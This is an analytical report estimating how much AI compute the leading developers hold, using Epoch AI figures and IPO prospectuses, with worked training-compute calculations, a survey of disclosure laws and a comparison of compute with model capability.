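Google and Meta do not disclose how much compute their AI laboratories get, so Epoch AI estimates both the parent company's chips and the laboratory's share. For Google, it starts with about 5 million H100e and assumes that 69% were running, which leaves 3.4 million. Google's finance chief said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute went to Google Cloud in 2025. That half includes chips that Google rents to others and business customers' use of Gemini, DeepMind's main family of models. The other half includes DeepMind's research, consumer use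 of Gemini, advertising and search.

DeepMind's share = 0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57% = 46%

The 35% and 57% are guesses. With an overall share of one third, DeepMind would have had 1.1 million H100e, slightly less than Anthropic. With two thirds, it would have had 2.3 million, clearly more than OpenAI.

Some indirect evidence supports a large share. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $16.8 billion in 2025 on a category that is mostly shared AI research, while OpenAI spent $19 billion on all research and development. But Alphabet's category also includes legal costs and philanthropy, and an unknown part of it went to salaries. SemiAnalysis estimated that about 40% of Google's compute went to training at DeepMind. That is difficult to reconcile with Google's statement that half was already going to its cloud business, because serving Gemini to consumers would use much of the rest.

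Meta had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips running, but it used many of them to choose posts and advertisements for its social networks. Epoch AI estimates its AI laboratory's share of this compute at 33% to 80%, a range it describes as rough and "vibe-sy". Meta said in early 2025 that most of that year's capital expenditure would go to its core business, but this doesn't show that the laboratory's share was low, because core business can include offices and ordinary servers. For example, if 70% of capital expenditure went on AI and 51% on the core business, the recommendation systems might take only 21% of capital expenditure, or 30% of the AI spending.

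### Less than half of the world's compute

Together the five developers used about 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the operating total. In its May newsletter, Epoch AI had estimated OpenAI's share of the world's compute at 10–15%, and the combined share of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at 20–30%. The ranges come mainly from uncertainty about how long new chips take to start running. If the delay is two quarters instead of one, the operating total falls from 16 million to about 12 million H100e.

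With a two-quarter delay, the operating shares implied by Epoch AI's model would give the five about 5.7 million H100e, or 47%. The claim that they used less than half therefore still holds, but narrowly. Dividing 6.1 million by 12 million would put them just above half, but that calculation ignores that a longer delay would also reduce the number of chips running at Google and Meta.

Use is also less concentrated than ownership. With the one-quarter delay, the squared shares of the five developers add about 325 points to the HHI. If no other user were larger than OpenAI, the full index could not exceed about 970, which is below the lowest value for owners, about 1,240. A few companies own the chips and rent many of them to a wider group, which includes some of their competitors.

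This could change within a few years. OpenAI's compute grew roughly fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, faster than the world's. Epoch AI gives an example in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world total, and their compute quadruples every year while the world's triples. Their combined share would reach 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five. The example is not a reliable forecast, because chip supply limits how fast any developer can grow. The computing capacity of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, while Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts growth in Anthropic's compute spending at fourfold a year.

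### What the prospectuses add

An American company must file a prospectus on Form S-1 before it sells shares to the public. SpaceX's became public in May 2026 and Anthropic's in October. OpenAI has filed only confidentially and has pushed its listing to 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*.

SpaceX's filing is the most useful for counting chips. It puts the combined capacity of Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 at about 1 gigawatt, and company statements give the number of chips in each phase. At the end of 2025, Colossus 1 had about 276,000 H100e and the first phase of Colossus 2 had about 278,000. Adding 61,000 for rented and smaller sites gives the 615,000 in the table. Epoch AI's documentation gives 635,000 because it includes a one-in-three chance that part of the next phase was already running.

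The filing also shows how quickly compute can move from one company to another. SpaceX agreed in May to rent compute to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice, according to the passage that the software developer Willison (2026) quotes. The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* reports that the contract would bring in nearly $45 billion over its full term. Anthropic gets all of Colossus 1 and an undisclosed part of Colossus 2.

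A second contract allows a rough estimate of that part's size. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026 for 110,000 GPUs, probably about 280,000 H100e. At the same price, Anthropic's $1.25 billion a month would pay for 380,000 H100e, about 100,000 more than Colossus 1 holds. The true number could be larger, since Anthropic may pay less for Colossus 1's older chips. Both contracts look expensive. Google's comes to $4.50 per H100e-hour, more than three times the $1.34 that Epoch AI assumes for long cloud contracts at the end of 2025.

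By mid-2026 SpaceX owned about 1.4 million H100e, but its AI lab, SpaceXAI, could use at most 1.1 million of them. An analyst who attributed all the compute at Colossus to SpaceXAI would include compute that its rivals use.

Anthropic's prospectus gives its spending, but not its capacity in gigawatts or a breakdown by type of chip. It still allows a better check on Anthropic's compute than Epoch AI had in September. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.19 million H100e for Anthropic relies mainly on an internal memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI had a reason to understate its rival's capacity, but press reports put Anthropic's cloud spending in 2025 at $6.8 billion, only 42% of OpenAI's, which made 1.4 gigawatts look too high.

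Anthropic's IPO prospectus records $7.3 billion of compute and infrastructure spending for 2025, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. Only $2.3 billion of that came in the first half, so second-half spending ran at about $10 billion a year. The reported rate for early 2026 is about $12 billion a year. At $1.34 per H100e-hour, these rates would pay for 850,000 to 1.02 million H100e. Reaching 1.19 million would require a price between about $0.95 and $1.15, which is possible because Anthropic uses many of Amazon's and Google's cheaper chips. The late surge in spending therefore explains much of the conflict between the memo and the press reports, though Epoch AI's median may be somewhat high.

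Anthropic's future commitments are much less informative. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* noted that the total was blacked out in the filing of 26 October. Fortune put it at up to $567 billion that day (Forlini 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*), while MarketWatch estimated up to $807 billion. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* later gave $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, about half of it due by 2030, plus at least $150 billion without fixed amounts. These figures cover different contracts on different terms, and much of the money will pay for chips that don't exist yet.

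### Two ways to estimate a training run

A developer's total compute is a different quantity from the compute it used to train a particular model. Researchers estimate the second in operations (FLOP), with either of two formulas:

training compute = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the pieces of text the model trains on. The 6 is the approximate number of operations for each parameter and token, about two to make a prediction and four to work out how to improve it.

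Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, to try both methods. It reported 30.84 million chip-hours, equivalent to 16,384 H100s running for 78 days, at 38–43% utilisation. An H100 can perform up to 989 trillion operations per second at the 16-bit precision Meta used.

30.84 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.40 ≈ 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens.

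6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The first result is 16% higher than Meta's own figure of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, perhaps because the chip-hours include restarts or later tuning. Using the H100's 8-bit speed by mistake would double the first result.

Few developers publish any of these inputs for their best models. Outsiders may have to guess a closed model's number of parameters from its price and speed, and a guess three times too high makes the compute estimate three times too high. Epoch AI says it has limited data on closed frontier models released after early 2025. No public estimates of training compute for the closed frontier models of 2026 would support a comparison between companies.

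### Why total compute does not reveal the largest run

If OpenAI had used all its 1.74 million H100e for a single 90-day training run, at 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision, the run would have used about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, around 140 times the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B. This ceiling is of very little use, because OpenAI also had around a billion users to serve, and only about half of its compute in 2025 went to research and development.

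Most of that half probably did not go to final training runs either. Developers also run experiments, generate synthetic data and train models that they never release. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* bases its conclusion on spending by OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. The Chinese figures come from the companies' own listing documents, which makes them better evidence than press reports. But Epoch AI had data on only three companies and could not tell why the proportions differed.

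Meta's case shows how large the error can be. In late 2024 it built a cluster of 100,000 H100s for training frontier models. The largest training run it disclosed the next year used 32,000, for Llama 4 Behemoth, a model it never released. Estimating the size of that run from the cluster would have given a figure about three times too high. Estimating it from all the compute in Meta's AI division, equivalent to about 248,000 H100s at the end of 2024, would have given one almost eight times too high.

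Anthropic's prospectus narrows the range a little. The company spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, including $2.4 billion to serve customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least 66% went on training, research and internal use, compared with at least 51% a year earlier. If the proportion at the end of 2025 was between those two, Anthropic had 610,000 to 790,000 H100e for this work. OpenAI had about 870,000. The two companies were therefore closer in research compute than in total compute, though Anthropic's figure includes its staff's everyday use of Claude.

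### What developers must report

Laws could require developers to disclose the missing numbers, but the two most relevant laws, in Europe and California, mostly use training compute to decide which developers have other duties.

| Rule | Threshold | What officials receive | What the public receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notice of each model above the threshold, and compute and training time on request | A list of models with "systemic risk" |
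| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Reports of serious safety incidents, and large developers' summaries of risk assessments | Large developers' safety frameworks, and a report on each new model |
| Federal order of 2023, until January 2025 | 10²⁶ FLOP for a run, 10²⁰ operations per second for a cluster | Details of training runs, and the location and power of clusters | No compute figures |

The EU's law gives a developer two weeks to notify the European Commission after its model meets the threshold or the developer knows that it will. The developer must also keep documentation that includes the training compute and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. The Commission's guidelines accept either of the two estimation methods. The public list can show that a model passed 10²⁵ operations, but Llama 3.1 405B was already well above that level in 2024. A list of names would not distinguish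 a model trained with 4 × 10²⁵ operations from one trained with a hundred times as many.

SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning as well as the original run. It does not require developers to publish the total, so a company that acknowledges its model is a frontier model under the law confirms only that it passed this threshold.

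President Biden's executive order of October 2023 came closest to requiring the data that a study of concentration needs. It told companies to report any large computing cluster, including its location, to the Commerce Department. The threshold was equivalent to about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision, so Colossus 1 would have qualified. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finished its rule for regular reports. Federal securities law has since produced more public information about developers' compute, although its purpose is to inform investors. It covers a company's spending and the contracts that matter to shareholders, but does not require companies to disclose the size of a training run.

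### Compute compared with capability

The simplest test is to compare the amount of compute with the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Developer | End of 2024 (H100e) | End of 2025 (H100e) | Growth | Ever held the record, March 2023 to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384,000 | 1,743,000 | 4.5× | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,583,000 | 3.8× | Yes |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 5.7× | Yes |
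| Meta | 248,000 | 996,000 | 4.0× | No |
| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 615,000 | 3.0× | No |

At the end of 2025, the three record-holders were also the three developers with the most compute. This is weak evidence because, with only five developers, a random choice of three would match the top three one time in ten. The match was less clear at the end of 2024, when Anthropic had slightly less compute than Meta and about the same as xAI, although the intervals are too wide to be sure of their order. The 2024 comparison would matter less if Anthropic set its records only after its compute had overtaken Meta's.

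SpaceXAI is a more recent exception. By mid-2026 it had up to 1.1 million H100e, about as many as Anthropic had six months earlier, but by September it had not set a record. Its next model, Grok 5, was in training in May, so SpaceXAI may have just needed more time. Google DeepMind probably had the second-most compute at the end of 2025, yet in May 2026 Epoch AI judged it behind OpenAI and Anthropic at coding tasks that a model carries out largely on its own.

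Good models also lead to more compute, because their developer earns the money to rent more chips. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, and it told investors that customers wanted more than its compute could supply. SpaceXAI had spare chips and rented them to Anthropic. A table of developers' compute and model capability would show a stronger correlation after that contract than before it, even if the extra chips had not yet improved any model.

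GPT-5 is the clearest counterexample to the idea that the largest training run produces the best model. OpenAI released it in August 2025, six months after GPT-4.5. It was the more capable of the two, but Epoch AI concluded that it had probably used less training compute. OpenAI seems to have started with a smaller model and put more effort into post-training, the later stage that uses methods such as reinforcement learning to improve a model's reasoning. This produced a larger improvement for the same compute. Both models came from the same company, so differences in funding or general expertise are unlikely to explain the result.

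But OpenAI's total compute was growing more than fourfold that year, and its researchers used much of it for experiments. They may have learned from those experiments how to train GPT-5 efficiently. GPT-5 is therefore strong evidence that the size of the final training run is a poor measure of capability, but much weaker evidence that a developer with few chips could have made the same discovery.

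Open-weight models, which anyone can download, provide another test. According to Epoch AI, the best of them have been about four months behind the best closed models since January 2026. In October it found a longer lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity, where the leading open-weight model was Z.ai's GLM-5.3. If the leaders' compute quadrupled every year, it would grow by a factor of about 1.6 in four months and 2 to 2.2 in six to seven months. If capability also depended only on compute, an open-weight developer would need more than 60% of the leaders' compute to be only four months behind.

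Z.ai and its Chinese competitors probably had much less compute than OpenAI. On the middle estimate, China had about 1.75 million H100e in total at the end of 2025, almost exactly as much as OpenAI alone used, though Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad. So these developers must have made up for some of their shortage of compute in other ways.

A company can catch up with less compute by training its model on a better model's answers, but another company must first have used its own compute to train the better model. Anthropic estimates that 5–7% of its revenue in 2026 came from customers who were breaking its terms of service, and Mint believes they probably included AI developers who were training their own models on Claude's answers. On revenue of $33 billion in the first nine months, that would be $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, though nobody has published how much of it came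 from such developers. The short lag behind the leaders therefore does not show that the companies catching up could lead with the compute they have.

The evidence fits a threshold better than a steady relationship between compute and capability. No company has set a capability record without access to a very large amount of compute, but among companies with that much, rank by compute is a poor guide to rank by capability. It is unclear whether the threshold is rising as fast as the leaders' compute, because little is public about how recent models were trained.

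### Separating compute from talent, data and algorithms

Suppose two models have the same score on the index, and their developers used 10²⁶ and 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train them. The first developer then had some other advantage that made up for using a third of the training compute. It could have had better researchers, cleaner data or a more efficient algorithm, or it might have used far more compute on experiments beforehand. The training totals measure the size of this advantage but don't identify its cause.

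To estimate how much compute contributes to a model's quality, a researcher would need to know the compute used for pre-training and post-training separately, the developer's total research compute over the previous year, the amount and origin of the data (including any that came from other companies' models), and the number of researchers who worked on the model. Even then, companies with more compute also tend to attract better researchers, so a simple comparison would count some of the effect of talent as an effect of compute.

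Controlled experiments could solve part of this problem. If a laboratory trained one model with an old algorithm and another with a new one, using the same data and compute, any difference in their scores would be due to the algorithm. Repeating the test with ten times the compute would show whether the new algorithm's advantage grew or shrank. Large developers routinely run experiments like these to decide what to build, but they rarely publish the results.

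The effect of talent is harder to isolate, because nobody can assign researchers to companies at random. Meta hired many leading researchers within a few months in 2025, which might have served as a natural experiment if the compute of its AI laboratory had not roughly quadrupled in the same year. An improvement in its models could have come from the new researchers or from the extra compute.

Training compute is the easiest record to obtain, because the EU's AI Office can already request it for every model above 10²⁵ FLOP. Publishing each total to two significant figures would reveal little about how a company trains its models, and would give researchers comparable numbers for the first time since early 2025. The totals would still leave out compute used for experiments, which no law in Europe or California requires developers to add up.
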